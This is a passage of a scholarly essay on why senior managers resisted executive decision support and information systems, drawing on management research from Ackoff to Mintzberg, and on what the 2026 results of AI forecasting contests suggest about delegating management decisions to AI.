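# Why senior managers resisted executive decision support systems, and what that predicts about delegating to AI

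## The systems and what was expected of top managers

Executive decision support systems are computer systems for the people who run an organization, such as its president, directors and division heads. Companies built them under a series of names from the 1960s until the early 2000s. Some of the systems supplied figures, some worked out the consequences of a choice, and some recommended a choice. Many of the managers they were meant for did not use them. Explanations range from clumsy keyboards to boardroom politics, and the reason matters again now that companies can delegate decisions to far more capable AI. The same thing could happen with AI if managers rejected the old systems because of what a senior manager's job is, but little follows for AI if they did so because the systems were bad.

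### Four kinds of system

The systems' names overlap, and vendors used them loosely, so following one decision through each system helps to tell them apart. Sales have slipped at an imaginary washing machine manufacturer, and the president must decide how many machines the main factory will build over the next twelve months. Building too many would fill the warehouses with unsold stock, while building too few would send dealers to a competitor. Cutting production would also mean laying people off.

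The management information system (MIS) came first, between about 1955 and 1970. It gathers the records of a company's routine operations and turns them into regular reports. Our president would have received a stack of printed paper each month, with units sold, units in stock and spending against budget. There was usually no screen and no way to ask a question the report did not already cover. Most computing at the time had even less to do with the president's decision. *The Impact of EDP on Management Organization and Managerial Work* (Myers, 1965) cites a survey that found nearly 5,000 computers in about 650 of the largest US corporations. Of the companies with computers, 99% used them for accounting and 74% for inventory control, but only 33% for business forecasting.

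A decision support system (DSS) is an interactive computer system that supplies data and models while a person makes the decision. Such systems became practical in the late 1960s, when terminals began to return answers quickly enough for a manager to ask another question. *The Impact of Interactive Visual Display Systems on the Management Planning Process* (Scott Morton and Stephens, 1968) reported an early example, in which line managers at Westinghouse Electric used a computer-driven display in their ordinary business. At the washing-machine company, the screen might show a curve of expected sales beside a curve of planned production. If the president, or more likely a planner, lowers the sales forecast by 10%, the model recalculates stock and cost for each month and draws new curves, but it does not pick a plan.

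By the early 1980s such models were common in business. *State of the Art of Research in Management Support Systems* (Scott Morton, 1983) cites a survey of 237 firms in which 53% had a financial modeling system. But a firm could own a model that its president never saw.

An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists to recommend or make a decision. Builders interview the specialists, record their facts and rules of thumb in a "knowledge base", and add a separate program, the "inference engine", which applies the rules to each case. For the washing machines, one rule might be that if stock exceeds ten weeks' sales and dealers' orders are falling, production should drop. The user answers questions on the screen and gets a recommendation, perhaps with a list of the rules behind it.

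In *Expert Systems*, Chang, Melamud and Seabrook (1983) surveyed the field for the clients of a British consultancy, after about 15 years of research. Of the 41 systems they listed, only one had made a real commercial difference. This was R1, which configured orders for a Digital Equipment computer, a very different task from drawing up a president's production plan. A typical system covered one narrow specialty, took years to build and could cost a million dollars or more. Four years later the same consultancy had changed its advice, and the Butler Cox Foundation (1987) told senior managers that expert systems were an opportunity to act on at once.

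The executive information system (EIS), which some authors call an executive support system, spread during the 1980s. It shows top managers summary figures and lets them open the detail beneath. Kelly's *Implementing an Executive Information System (EIS)* describes graphs, reports that pick out exceptional figures, and a mouse or touchscreen in place of typed commands. The president of the washing-machine company would see national sales marked as below target and touch the figure to see sales by region, then by dealer within a region ("drilling down"). If nearly all the decline came from one region, the president would instead ask what had gone wrong there, and might leave the factory unchanged.

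Kelly's real examples are similar. The chief executive of Duracell traced a productivity problem to salespeople in Germany who were spending their time on small stores. The president of Lockheed-Georgia, an aircraft maker, watched employees' contributions to blood drives and charity appeals as a rough measure of morale.

Scott Morton's distinction between a DSS and an executive system is roughly that most DSSs rest on a model of one class of decision, while most executive systems retrieve data on whatever is worrying the manager. The more important distinction for delegation is between systems that advise the person who decides and systems that replace that person by making the decision themselves. Scott Morton left much of the work on expert systems out of his review because its main aim was to replace the manager. An MIS, a DSS and an EIS all leave the president to decide the production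 plan. An expert system can do so as well, but its builders often hoped it would make the decision itself.

### Sorting decisions by how far a computer could take them

The usual view of where computers belonged in management comes from Gorry and Scott Morton's *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971). They complained that after fifteen years of investment, very few systems had made much difference to how managers made decisions, and that most so-called management information systems (MIS) did routine data processing. They blamed the lack of a way to classify the decisions themselves, and created one by crossing two older classifications.

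Robert Anthony, an accounting scholar, divided managerial work by purpose. Strategic planning sets an organization's objectives and the resources for reaching them, management control ensures that people use those resources well, and operational control ensures that specific tasks get done. Herbert Simon separated decisions that have a definite procedure from those that are novel or too important to treat by routine. Gorry and Scott Morton called the first kind "structured" and the second "unstructured".

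They made the distinction exact with Simon's three phases of a decision: intelligence (noticing that there is something to decide), design (working out possible courses of action) and choice. A decision is fully structured if someone can write a rule for all three. Reordering a stock item with steady demand is like this, since a reorder point signals the problem, a formula gives the quantity, and nobody needs to deliberate. If one or two of the phases resist a rule, the decision is semi-structured, which means that part of it can be reduced to a procedure and part needs judgment. If all three do, a computer can only provide data and display it usefully. These are some of their examples from the two ends of the scale:

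| | Operational control | Management control | Strategic planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Structured** | Order entry; reordering stock | Analyzing variances from budget; short-term forecasts | Mix of tankers in an oil fleet; factory location |
| **Unstructured** | Job-shop scheduling; managing a project's costs | Preparing a budget; sales and production planning | Mergers and acquisitions; new products |

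The president's production plan falls under unstructured management control. In this grid, the seniority of a decision is separate from how structured it is. Choosing a factory's location is a strategic decision that a model can largely settle, while scheduling jobs on a shop floor is an operational decision that can call for judgment. But Gorry and Scott Morton thought that the decisions that really concerned senior managers were mostly unstructured, and that nearly all the computing effort had gone into structured operational control.

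The grid's columns also differ in the information they require. Operational control needs frequent, detailed and accurate internal data. Strategic planning uses broad summaries, many of them from outside the company, at irregular intervals and with less need for precision. On this view, it was a mistake to expect that adding up warehouse records would produce a system for top managers. *An Experimental Validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton Framework*, a later laboratory study with MBA students, firmly supported the idea that information needs vary across the types of system as the grid implies. However, the participants were not executives, and the result has no bearing on whether a senior manager would use a system that fitted the grid perfectly.

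The boundary between structured and unstructured decisions also moves. Reordering stock was once the work of a well-paid middle manager, but by 1971 a formula did it better for standard items. Gorry and Scott Morton expected more decisions to become structured in the same way. They did not expect managers to disappear, because for every problem solved there would be ten more to attend to. They offered no evidence for this claim.

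### What the forecasters expected

Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler had predicted much larger changes in "Management in the 1980s", published in 1958. According to a later summary in Harvard Business Review, they expected computers and management science to shrink middle management, leave top managers with more of the creative work and shift control back to the center of large companies.

Simon went further in a 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", which is quoted at length in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002). Simon wrote that in much less than twenty-five years people would have the technical capability of "substituting machines for any and all human functions in ...". He added that this capability would not determine how people used the machines, which would depend on comparative advantage, the principle that work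 goes to whoever is relatively better at it.

Simon's example supposes that computers are a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, and that the quality of the work is the same either way. An hour of computer time then saves a hundred executive hours on investments or ten on grievances. The company does best to give the investments to the computer and the grievances to the executives, although the computer is faster at both. This holds only if computer time is scarce. Once a company can cheaply buy enough of it for both tasks, it needs some reason other than speed to keep executives on grievances.

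Neither forecast had come true by the mid-1980s. Middle management had grown, and in many companies, according to Peter Drucker's essay *Slimming Management's Midriff*, it had been growing three or four times faster than sales. *What's the Future of Middle Management?* (Gavett and Sawhney, 2025) reports that middle managers' share of the US labor force has risen despite predictions of their demise.

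The evidence on centralization was mixed from the start. Myers describes a parts business where a new inventory system removed 25 supervisors from the depots and added three at the home office, but also describes a study of eight companies that found no clear trend. Twenty years later, in *The Difficulty of Projecting Impacts from Trajectories of Emerging Technologies*, Turner (1985) still knew of no research showing that centralized systems centralized control.

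In 1966 Leavitt, one of the forecasters, wrote with Klahr in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs* that computers had not much affected top managers' jobs. They thought it was too early to judge, and expected programs that worked by making good guesses to reach the upper levels of management within some years. They also remarked, about the hope of giving top executives any information at will, that "no one is quite sure what they should will". Scott Morton and Rockart (1983), in *Implications of Changes in Information Technology for Corporate Strategy*, looked back over almost a quarter of a century and found little evidence that Leavitt and Whisler had been right. They were not surprised, because until then companies had mostly computerized their paperwork.

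The failed forecasts are poor evidence that managers resisted. Simon's twenty-five-year forecast period ended in 1985, when, as Turner noted, common-sense understanding and machine learning were still unsolved problems. No machine could run a company, so no president had rejected one. Langlois, who thinks Simon's account of the division of labor holds up remarkably well, emphasizes economics. In his account, people end up handling the ambiguous and surprising cases while machines handle the well-defined ones. That would keep computers out of much of the president's work even if managers did not resist them.

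### Four things that go by the name of resistance

When a company installed a system for its senior managers, "resistance" could mean several things. The president of the washing-machine company might never touch it, or might use it through staff, who would operate it and pass on the output. Kelly regards using it through staff as a loss, because the analyst at the keyboard learns more than the manager does, and he cites an executive who said, "Your staff really can't help you think." But presidents normally hand work to subordinates, and in this case the model's results still inform the decision.

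A president might also read the output and ignore it, leaving production unchanged even though the model's results supported a cut. This is an override if the output included a recommendation and the president considered it before setting it aside. An override may be wise or foolish, depending on what the president knew. Finally, a manager may use a system for a while and then abandon it. Kelly quotes a practitioner whose clients usually liked a new set of figures at first but had tired of it within a year.

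These need separating because the usual measures mix them up. A count of who logs in records zero both for a president who has never heard of the system and for one who gets its results from an assistant every Monday. It records a president who looks at the screen daily but ignores what it shows as a regular user. It can reveal abandonment only if someone repeats the count later.

Leaving a poor system alone is not a failing either. Kelly describes a marketing vice-president who had spent several hundred thousand dollars on an EIS. At the final briefing, the developers showed graphs of sales, market share and profit. The vice-president asked for market share and advertising expense over the past ten years, but the system had no access to historical data. The project ended in that meeting. Anyone counting failed executive systems would include this one, but the vice-president had asked a sensible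 question and drawn a sensible conclusion from the answer.

### Contingent and durable barriers

The vice-president's obstacle was a contingent barrier, one that disappears when the technology becomes cheaper, easier to use or more capable, even if the manager's job stays the same. A durable barrier comes from the manager's responsibility, relationships or power, and remains when the technology improves. The test is whether the manager would still have the same reason not to use an ideal system while answering to the same board and having to persuade the same colleagues. If that reason would disappear, the barrier is contingent.

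Better technology can remove barriers such as missing data, awkward keyboards and high prices. But Kelly reports that some subordinates fear an EIS because it directs their superiors' attention to them, and that they spend a great deal of time trying to outwit or discredit it. A faster system with more detail would give them more to fear. At the washing-machine factory, somebody has to answer to the workers and the board for the layoffs, however good the forecast. That may be a reason to keep a machine from making the decision, but it is no reason to refuse its advice. A lasting barrier to replacing managers with a system can therefore be no barrier to using the system to support them.

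Gorry and Scott Morton held in 1971 that supporting top managers was "not principally a technical problem", and that if it had been, someone would have solved it. They thought companies lacked analysts with the skill to draw out a manager's picture of the business and turn it into a model. A machine that could do this in conversation would remove the obstacle without changing the manager's job, so by this test the barrier is contingent rather than durable, even though they did not consider it mainly technical.

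As contingent barriers fall, the durable ones account for more of any remaining refusal. RAND's *What have computers to do with management?* (1959) argued similarly that as programmers solved the technical problems, the choice between person and computer would depend less on feasibility and more on the economic and other consequences.

Nobody can run the test directly. The nearest substitute is to find managers whose jobs stayed much the same while their systems improved, and see whether they behaved differently. Even then, the reasons people give can be hard to classify. In the survey of 237 firms that Scott Morton cites, the two biggest barriers to using financial models were cost and the lack of someone to champion the model. Cost is plainly contingent. Scott Morton took the need for a champion as a sign that builders were selling a model when they should have been solving a business problem,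 which would make the second barrier contingent too. But if a model needed a champion because only a powerful person could make colleagues accept its results, a better model would still have needed one.

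## Early arguments that computers would not suit top managers

Between 1966 and 1983 several business-school professors tried to explain why computers did so little for senior managers. Most of them built or studied computer systems for managers and wanted the systems to succeed. They blamed the information the systems supplied, the kind of work top managers do, models nobody could follow, and the threat to managers' standing. Each explanation implies a different outcome when the technology improves, so some of them can now be checked.

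### Ackoff and the flood of information

Russell Ackoff, an operations researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, built mathematical models of business problems. In *Management Misinformation Systems* (1967), he wrote that most of the management information systems he had seen in operation fell short of expectations and that some had failed outright. He blamed five assumptions that designers made, usually without stating them.

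Ackoff thought managers suffered more from a surplus of irrelevant information than from the lack of relevant information that designers assumed was their main problem. He had seen a daily stock report of about 600 pages going from desk to desk. If he was right, a system that adds data without filtering or condensing it will not change what managers do.

Ackoff and his colleagues ran a small experiment on condensing research articles. Writers cut four good and four poor articles to two-thirds and one-third of their length by deleting words, and graduate students were tested on different versions. Students who read the one-third versions scored about as well as those who read the full articles. For the poor articles, students who read only the abstract did even better. Only two students read each version, which Ackoff admitted was too few for general conclusions.

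Designers also asked managers what information they wanted and assumed that they needed it. Ackoff argued that people who do not understand a problem ask for everything to be safe. At one oil company, marketing managers named almost seventy variables that might affect sales at a new service station. Researchers added about half that number and built a forecasting equation from the 35 or so that proved statistically significant. An operations research team then made better predictions with one variable, the flow of traffic past the site.

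Even the right information might not lead to a better decision. Many business problems have too many possible solutions for anyone to find a good one by intuition, and people are poor at combining probabilities. Ackoff's example was the chance that two people in a group of 25 share a birthday, which is about 57%, much higher than most people guess. He wanted systems to provide decision rules or feedback on past decisions where managers could not use the facts well on their own.

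The fourth assumption was that better communication between departments improves a company's performance. Ackoff gave a simplified account of a department store where one department set prices and another bought the stock. Suppose the pricing department sets a price at which it expects to sell 100 units but might sell 120. It asks for 120, because running out would hurt its sales figures. The purchasing department, whose managers look good when stock turns over quickly, has the same forecasts and buys only 100. When the pricing department finds out, it changes its price to suit the smaller supply and again asks for the most it might sell, and the purchasing department cuts the order again. With perfect communication, this would have continued until the store bought and sold nothing. The store avoided that by forbidding the two departments to communicate.

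Finally, designers believed that a manager needed to know how to use a system but not how it worked. The chairman of a medium-sized company asked Ackoff whether to let a division replace its $2 million stock-control computer with one costing several times as much. Ackoff asked for some old daily reports and plotted the stock of individual parts on graph paper. The program had the maximum stock level and the reorder level mixed up, so it kept ordering parts that the warehouse was full of. The system cost almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced. The division's managers could have asked the same simple questions, but they did not feel competent to.

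In *Management Misinformation Systems*, an essay that borrows Ackoff's title, Lyytinen and Grover (2017) credit him with shattering popular assumptions about how to design and use information systems. But his evidence is mostly stories from his own work, and companies whose systems worked well had less reason to call him in. Most of the barriers he described could also be fixed. Software that could read the 600 pages and report the five lines that matter would remove the first barrier, and the stock-control program had a bug. But the department store's two departments had conflicting targets, so a faster system would only have brought purchases and sales to zero sooner.

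### Dearden and the pace of top management

In *The Myth of Real-Time Management Information* (1966), John Dearden of Harvard Business School argued that top managers had little use for systems that update their records as events happen and answer questions at once. Top managers make long-range plans, compare results with budgets over weeks or months, and choose and assess subordinates, and he argued that figures only minutes old do not improve any of this work. In *MIS Is a Mirage* (1972), he added that no single group of experts could design one integrated system for a whole company, because its functions need such different information. In 1983, when some chief executives had begun to use terminals, he wrote in the *Sloan Management Review* that he still thought the computer would not change the job of top management.

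If this argument is right, faster and fuller data will leave the top job much the same. The president of the washing-machine company, for example, would probably draw up the same twelve-month production plan whether the latest sales figures were an hour or a week old. The prediction held up well while Dearden was writing, judging by Scott Morton and Rockart's 1983 review.

But Dearden's argument applies only to systems that deliver information. It gives no reason to reject a machine that could draw up a good production plan. To rule out such a machine, he would have needed the further premise that a computer cannot answer the unstructured questions top managers deal with.

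### Unstructured questions and the forecasts of 2026

Other writers of the period, including Gorry and Scott Morton, did accept something like that premise. Ackoff thought that a system should take over a decision, at least in part, if people could model it adequately and find the best answer. If they had a model but couldn't find the best answer, the computer should help them compare the options. If they couldn't build a model, they had to do research or fall back on judgment.

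Ackoff also asserted that no fully computerized system could be as flexible and adaptive as one that combined people and machines. His example was a company with a computer model for each of about 200 marketing areas. Managers tested their monthly policies on the models. When an area's results differed from the forecast by more than chance would explain, researchers looked for the cause and corrected the model if necessary. It sounds like a good system, but Ackoff had no fully computerized one to compare it with.

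The testable form of the premise is that machines will do much worse than skilled people at questions for which nobody can write a procedure. Forecasting world events is a fair test. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the example of whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia. No formula can settle such a question in advance, but forecasts can be checked once the outcome is known.

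AI now forecasts about as well as the best people. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). It was the first time an AI had won, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

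A separate comparison by Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the cup, ended in a statistical tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 93% of the time. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot.

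The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench benchmark, has also concluded that AI has probably caught up with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional forecasting record. On the benchmark's scale, always answering 50-50 scores 50 and perfect forecasting scores 100. Harford gives the scores as 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialized AI and 62.8 for ordinary people, so even the best forecasters of either kind are far from perfect. The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

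The early critics wrongly assumed that a computer needs a procedure written for the specific problem. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), AI forecasters are usually general-purpose models inside a program that leads them through a long research process. They can address a question about Ukrainian politics without anyone first writing down the rules of Ukrainian politics. The general claim that computers cannot handle unstructured questions is therefore false, and any barrier based on it depended on the technology of the time.

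Still, a forecast is only part of a decision. In Simon's terms, people had already done the intelligence work for these contests by picking the questions, and there were no courses of action to design. A manager also needs forecasts of what would happen under different courses of action. The president of the washing-machine company wants to know whether sales will fall, and also what will happen to them if the factory cuts production by 10%.

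*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier and found that it did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 thought AI was improving but still behind the top superforecasters, and a new benchmark was forthcoming.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead. Suppose a forecaster correctly says that sales will probably be low next year if the company cuts production this year. This may be because companies cut production when demand is already falling, in which case the cut does no harm. The president needs to know what the cut itself would cause, but cannot observe the same year both with and without it. Researchers at the institute are therefore using a computer strategy game, where they can reload a saved position, change one thing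 and see what difference it makes.

People and machines also both forecast some subjects badly. Alexander notes that top forecasters of both kinds have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, and that in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year. A company should be wary of long-range plans that depend on such forecasts, but these errors are no reason to prefer a human forecaster.

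### Models that managers could not follow

Managers might refuse a system that forecasts well if they do not understand how it works. John Little, who taught at MIT's Sloan School of Management, thought this was a large part of the problem. In *Models and Managers* (1970), he argued that managers hardly ever used the models that management scientists built for them. Managers answer for the results of their decisions, so they prefer a rough analysis they understand to a complicated one they do not. This implies that they will start to use models if the models become easier to understand and control, even if they do not become more accurate.

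Little set out six requirements for a model. It should be simple, meaning easy to understand, and robust, meaning hard to get absurd answers from. It should be easy to control, so that the user knows what inputs would produce a given output, and adaptive, so that people can adjust it as new information arrives. It should be complete enough to include important factors even when someone has to estimate them by judgment. It should also be easy to communicate with, which in 1970 meant that the user could change the inputs quickly at a terminal and understand the results.

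His own example was a model for setting advertising budgets. It asks the manager what would happen to market share with no advertising, with as much as anyone could use, and with 50% more than the amount that holds share steady. It then fits a curve to the answers:

share = min + (max − min) × A^c / (d + A^c)

Here *A* is advertising as a multiple of the steady level, *min* and *max* are the shares with no advertising and with unlimited advertising, and *c* and *d* set the curve's shape. Suppose the washing-machine company has 10% of the market, and its president thinks that share would fall to 6% without advertising, rise to 11.5% with 50% more advertising, and never exceed 14%. These estimates make *d* equal to 1 and *c* about 1.9. The curve then predicts a share of a little over 12% if the company doubles its advertising and a little under 8% if it halves it. If the president disagrees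 with these predictions, he or she can see which estimates to question.

In *Comments on "Models and Managers"* (2004), Little described "remarkable growth" in managerial models for practice over fifty years, but we can't tell from this growth how many presidents used the models themselves.

An AI forecaster meets some of Little's requirements far better than anything he could have built. A manager can question it in ordinary language, and it can look up the day's news and take account of a competitor's bad temper as readily as an advertising budget. But it is not simple, and the user cannot work out which inputs would lead to a given answer. Asking it to explain its answer is only a partial remedy because, as Harford observes, language models and human experts are both good at producing plausible justifications.

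How much this matters depends on why managers wanted to understand the model. If they only wanted a reason to trust it, a good track record may be enough. Presidents already rely on lawyers and engineers whose reasoning they cannot follow. Ackoff wanted companies to record every decision with its predicted outcome and compare the prediction with what happened, which would work just as well for an AI system. A track record could therefore probably overcome the barrier for routine forecasts. Mergers are harder because a company may make only one or two during a president's career, too few to build a long record.

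Managers may also need to understand a decision because they have to defend it and carry it out. Harford makes a related point that the process of forecasting is often valuable, as well as the final number. A scenario-planning exercise brings experts and decision makers together to think about what might happen, and a president who simply asks a machine for the answer misses that discussion, however accurate the answer is. But this is a problem with one way of using AI, since the president could hold the same meeting and consider the AI's forecast there.

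### A system that works too well

Chris Argyris, who studied behavior in organizations, predicted in *Management Information Systems* (1971) that executives would resist these systems if they achieved their designers' highest hopes. Executives would have less freedom to act and would experience what he called psychological failure. They would face double binds, where every option carries a penalty. Leadership would depend more on competence and less on formal power, and executives would feel less essential. The specialists who built the systems were poorly equipped to handle the resistance this would produce.

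Suppose the washing-machine company's model has been right about production for three years, and everyone knows it. The president then seems unnecessary when following its advice and stubborn when rejecting it. If the plan succeeds, the model gets the credit. A junior planner who understands the model may have more influence in a meeting than a vice-president.

Little would expect this company's managers to use the system more as it improved, while Argyris would expect them to resist it more. The record of the 1970s does not show which of them was right, because hardly any system then came close to its designers' hopes. A president ignoring a stack of printouts was no evidence that he felt threatened by them. Argyris's prediction was about systems that met those hopes. The forecasting results of 2026 come much closer to that, at least for one part of a manager's work, but they do not show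 whether managers resist as a result.

There are reasons to doubt that all top managers would resist. A shift from rank to competence would hurt executives whose rank exceeds their competence, but it would help capable subordinates and perhaps a new president who has yet to earn respect. The threat Argyris described is a lasting barrier, but a stronger one to systems that replace executives' decisions than to systems that support them. A president who consults a system privately can take credit for its good advice, but not if the company lets the system set production itself.

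### Information as a source of power

Peter Keen of MIT shifted the argument from managers' feelings to their interests. In *Information Systems and Organizational Change*, a working paper that became a journal article the following year, Keen (1980) gave four reasons why so many systems were technical successes but organizational failures. First, information plays only a small part in how organizations make decisions, a point he supported with Henry Mintzberg's observations of managers at work. Second, people simplify problems and rely on experience. Third, organizations change in small steps. Fourth, data are a political resource, so a system that redistributes them affects the interests of particular groups.

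The political reason has the most serious consequences. Some departments have influence only because they hold figures that others lack. Police agencies, for example, kept data from mayors and budget offices to protect their independence. Keen concluded that people who would lose influence will try to stop a new system, which he called "counterimplementation", and that this can happen even when the system works well.

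Open opposition is risky and seldom necessary. Keen borrowed a list of subtler tactics from the political scientist Eugene Bardach. In "Pile On", opponents welcome a project and enlarge it until it collapses. When one US state passed a law requiring measures of teachers' performance, its education department proposed six comprehensive programs and scheduled about thirty public meetings. These produced 44 measures, and the program failed. In "Odd Man Out", a manager supports a project just enough to be able to say "I told you so" later. In "Reputation", an ambitious manager sponsors the most advanced system, takes credit for boldness and has moved to another job by the time it fails.

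Keen recommended keeping projects small and putting them under a "fixer", a senior person with enough authority to bargain with everyone affected. His account would also explain why financial models needed a champion, since someone usually stood to lose from them.

He did not think all resistance was selfish, and remarked that "many innovations are dumb ideas". This makes his theory hard to test, because someone who opposes a bad system may behave the same way as someone with something to hide.

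Lynne Markus, also at MIT at the time, offered a way to tell them apart. Markus (1983), in *Power, politics, and MIS implementation*, compared three explanations of resistance. It may come from something in the people, from poor design, or from the way a system's features interact with the organization that uses it. In the political version of the interaction explanation, people resist a system that would cost them power and support one that would give them more. The explanations lead to different predictions:

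| Cause of resistance | Who resists | What would end it | Would better technology help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | The same people, whatever the system | Training, or different managers | Only if the old system was too hard for them |
| The system | Most users, whatever their position | A better design | Yes |
| A shift in power | Those who lose by it, while those who gain use the system | A change in who gets the information or the credit | Not by itself |

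The best evidence therefore comes from cases where different groups used the same system. Markus (1981), in *Implementation Politics*, studied a production-planning system that a company introduced in two plants of the same division. It succeeded in one and failed in the other. Because the software was the same, bad design alone cannot explain the difference. The plants could still have differed in their staff or training, so the comparison does not prove that power was the cause.

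The power argument implies that presidents should have welcomed executive information systems and their subordinates should have resisted them, as Kelly says some did. Keen's examples mostly involve departments and specialists protecting their data from the people above them, and a president usually gains when a system breaks up these monopolies. If presidents also stayed away, power over data cannot be the main reason, unless the system also exposed them to someone else's scrutiny.

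A capable AI forecaster could weaken a president's authority, which rests partly on the belief that the person at the top has the best judgment of where the business is going. Alexander notes that a forecast from a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. Now a board member or a union negotiator can ask an AI whether the president's sales forecast is realistic. The company may not control that AI, since some of the world's most powerful companies control the systems such forecasts depend on, as Harford points out.

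If Keen and Markus were right, presidents will be more willing to use AI whose answers only they can see than equally accurate AI that also reports to the board. This will be hard to test by asking them. Keen warned that people who block a system do not boast about it, and that it usually takes a skilled observer to work out what happened.

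## Studies that watched and interviewed executives

Keen's skilled observers were rare, but from the 1960s a few researchers went into organizations to watch senior managers work, or to interview them and the people who ran their computer systems. They learned a good deal about how senior managers spend their days, which explains some of the refusals to use a computer, but much less about why particular managers refused.

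### Five chief executives and a stopwatch

As a doctoral student at MIT, Henry Mintzberg attended a conference there on how computers would affect managers. He recalls in *The Manager's Job* that the participants repeated themselves for two days. They all worked with managers, and some were managers themselves, but they had no framework for describing what managers did, so Mintzberg decided to observe managers at work.

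Most earlier researchers had given managers a diary form with boxes to tick. Mintzberg, in *Structured Observation as a Method to Study Managerial Work* (1970), objected that a researcher has to decide what managers do before printing such a form, and then learns only how often they do it. He spent a week with each of five chief executives instead. He noted every meeting, call and letter in his own words as it happened, and settled on categories afterwards. The five ran a consulting firm, a hospital, a school system, a technology company and a consumer goods manufacturer. Their 202 hours of work divided up like this:

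| Activity | Number | Average length | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled meetings | 105 | 68 minutes | 59% |
| Desk work | 179 | 15 minutes | 22% |
| Unscheduled meetings | 101 | 12 minutes | 10% |
| Telephone calls | 133 | 6 minutes | 6% |
| Tours and chance meetings | 29 | 11 minutes | 3% |

Almost half of the executives' activities lasted less than nine minutes, and only a tenth lasted more than an hour. Reports on operations, which would include printouts from a management information system, made up 18% of their incoming mail. The executives skimmed about a third of their mail and studied only 6%.

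Mintzberg shows how he recorded events by describing a morning in the life of a composite executive, "Mr. M." At 8:20 a plant manager phones to report a fire that did $30,000 of damage. Soon after ten, Mr. M. passes the medical center on his way to look at the machines and notices that the medical department is not using the space it has. About half an hour later he calls the controller to say that, for this reason, the department does not need its new wing.

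Mintzberg later wrote that the executives he watched were "fundamentally indistinguishable from their counterparts of a hundred years ago" (quoted in Rockart and DeLong, 1986, *Executive Support Systems and the Nature of Executive Work*). They looked for information by word of mouth, and the computer had apparently not changed how they worked. People often cited these findings as proof that computers had no place in the executive suite.

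Mintzberg finished his dissertation in 1968, when hardly any chief executive had a computer terminal, so his findings do not prove that executives would reject decision support systems. He thought managers test their choices against "mental models", or pictures of how their organization and its surroundings work. He also thought management scientists could help by supplying better models, and wanted them to do so.

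Executives' time is broken into short stretches, but this is a barrier only if a system is slow to use. An executive with nine minutes between visitors can't use a system that needs twenty minutes of typing, but could easily use one that answers a spoken question in seconds.

Information passed by word of mouth is harder to replace. Isenberg's *How Senior Managers Think* (1988) opens with a division head phoning a former subordinate to ask about a new task force. Within three minutes he has also learned the agenda of the president's next staff meeting and heard that the president's telex from Osaka sounded enthusiastic. He asks the man to call at once with any further news. A computer could have supplied the agenda, but the rest came from a former subordinate who still called him "boss".

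Rockart and DeLong quote another researcher, Huber, who expected that much politically or socially sensitive information would never be available through computers. Huber thought computers would help by letting executives spend less time on less sensitive material and more on gossip. Better technology does not remove the barrier to getting sensitive information, because people choose whom to confide in. They may be even more careful around a system that records what they tell it.

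### Agendas that nobody writes down

Mintzberg spent a week with each executive, which showed the pace of the work but was too short to follow an issue to its end. *General Managers* (Kotter, 2010), a reissue of a book from the early 1980s, describes a longer study of 15 general managers in nine US corporations. Between 1976 and 1981, Kotter typically spent almost a month on each manager over the course of a year. He picked people who seemed to be doing well, so he could not show whether failing managers work differently. All 15 were men, and most ran divisions. Only one headed a whole company.

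As Rockart and DeLong summarize his results, general managers mainly build an agenda, a loose set of goals and plans, and a network of people who can help with it, often hundreds or even thousands of them. The agendas were compatible with the company's formal plans, which consisted mostly of detailed financial figures for the next three months to five years. But the agendas had fewer figures and more strategy, and they covered both the next 30 days and the next 5 to 20 years. They always included goals and priorities that weren't in any written document.

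This makes it hard to delegate a decision to any system that works from a company's records. Suppose the president of the washing-machine company intends to sell the main factory in six years and has told only two people. A production plan could look excellent on every figure in the database and still be wrong because it ignores the sale. The president could tell the system about the sale, and a conversational system could prompt for such information. But the president might not want that intention on file, and a faster computer would not remove that concern.

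Daniel Isenberg of Harvard Business School observed managers at work, asked what was on their minds at particular moments and pressed them to reflect on it. In a study of 12 division managers, published in 1984, he found that they thought mainly about how to get the organization's processes to work and about one or two critical issues or very general goals.

Butler Cox Foundation's *IT Issues for the Boardroom* (1985) summarizes further results that he presented to a conference of computing managers. These came from a four-year study of selected company presidents. People and relationships took up 45% of the thoughts he sampled, business strategy and structure about 28%, and technology 1.5%. The percentages are rough because people don't report their own thinking reliably, but the gap between 45% and 1.5% is very large.

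Isenberg also concluded that senior managers rarely make substantive decisions. In his view, they manage a network of connected problems and act on one when an opportunity comes up. Experts may disagree about what the problem is, its symptoms shift, and the goals conflict, so managers act on little data and use the result to understand the problem better. Our president might drop one shift at the factory, see how the dealers react, and only then realize that the real question is whether to keep making that model.

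A system that needs a well-defined question is little help with this. Isenberg told designers that a good executive system should help its user connect general goals with particular actions, discover new goals and change plans midway. He thought information technology had so far supported only the rational, step-by-step side of management. Using the system he described would be more like having a conversation than reading a screen of sales figures. The barrier he found is largely contingent, since a better tool could remove most of it.

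### Why decision support was a middle-management idea

In 1980 and 1981, John Rockart and Michael Treacy of MIT studied the systems themselves. *Executive Information Support Systems* (1980) reports on 20 companies that used computers to inform top managers. Rockart and Treacy begin with repetition in explaining why the DSS had so little to offer those managers.

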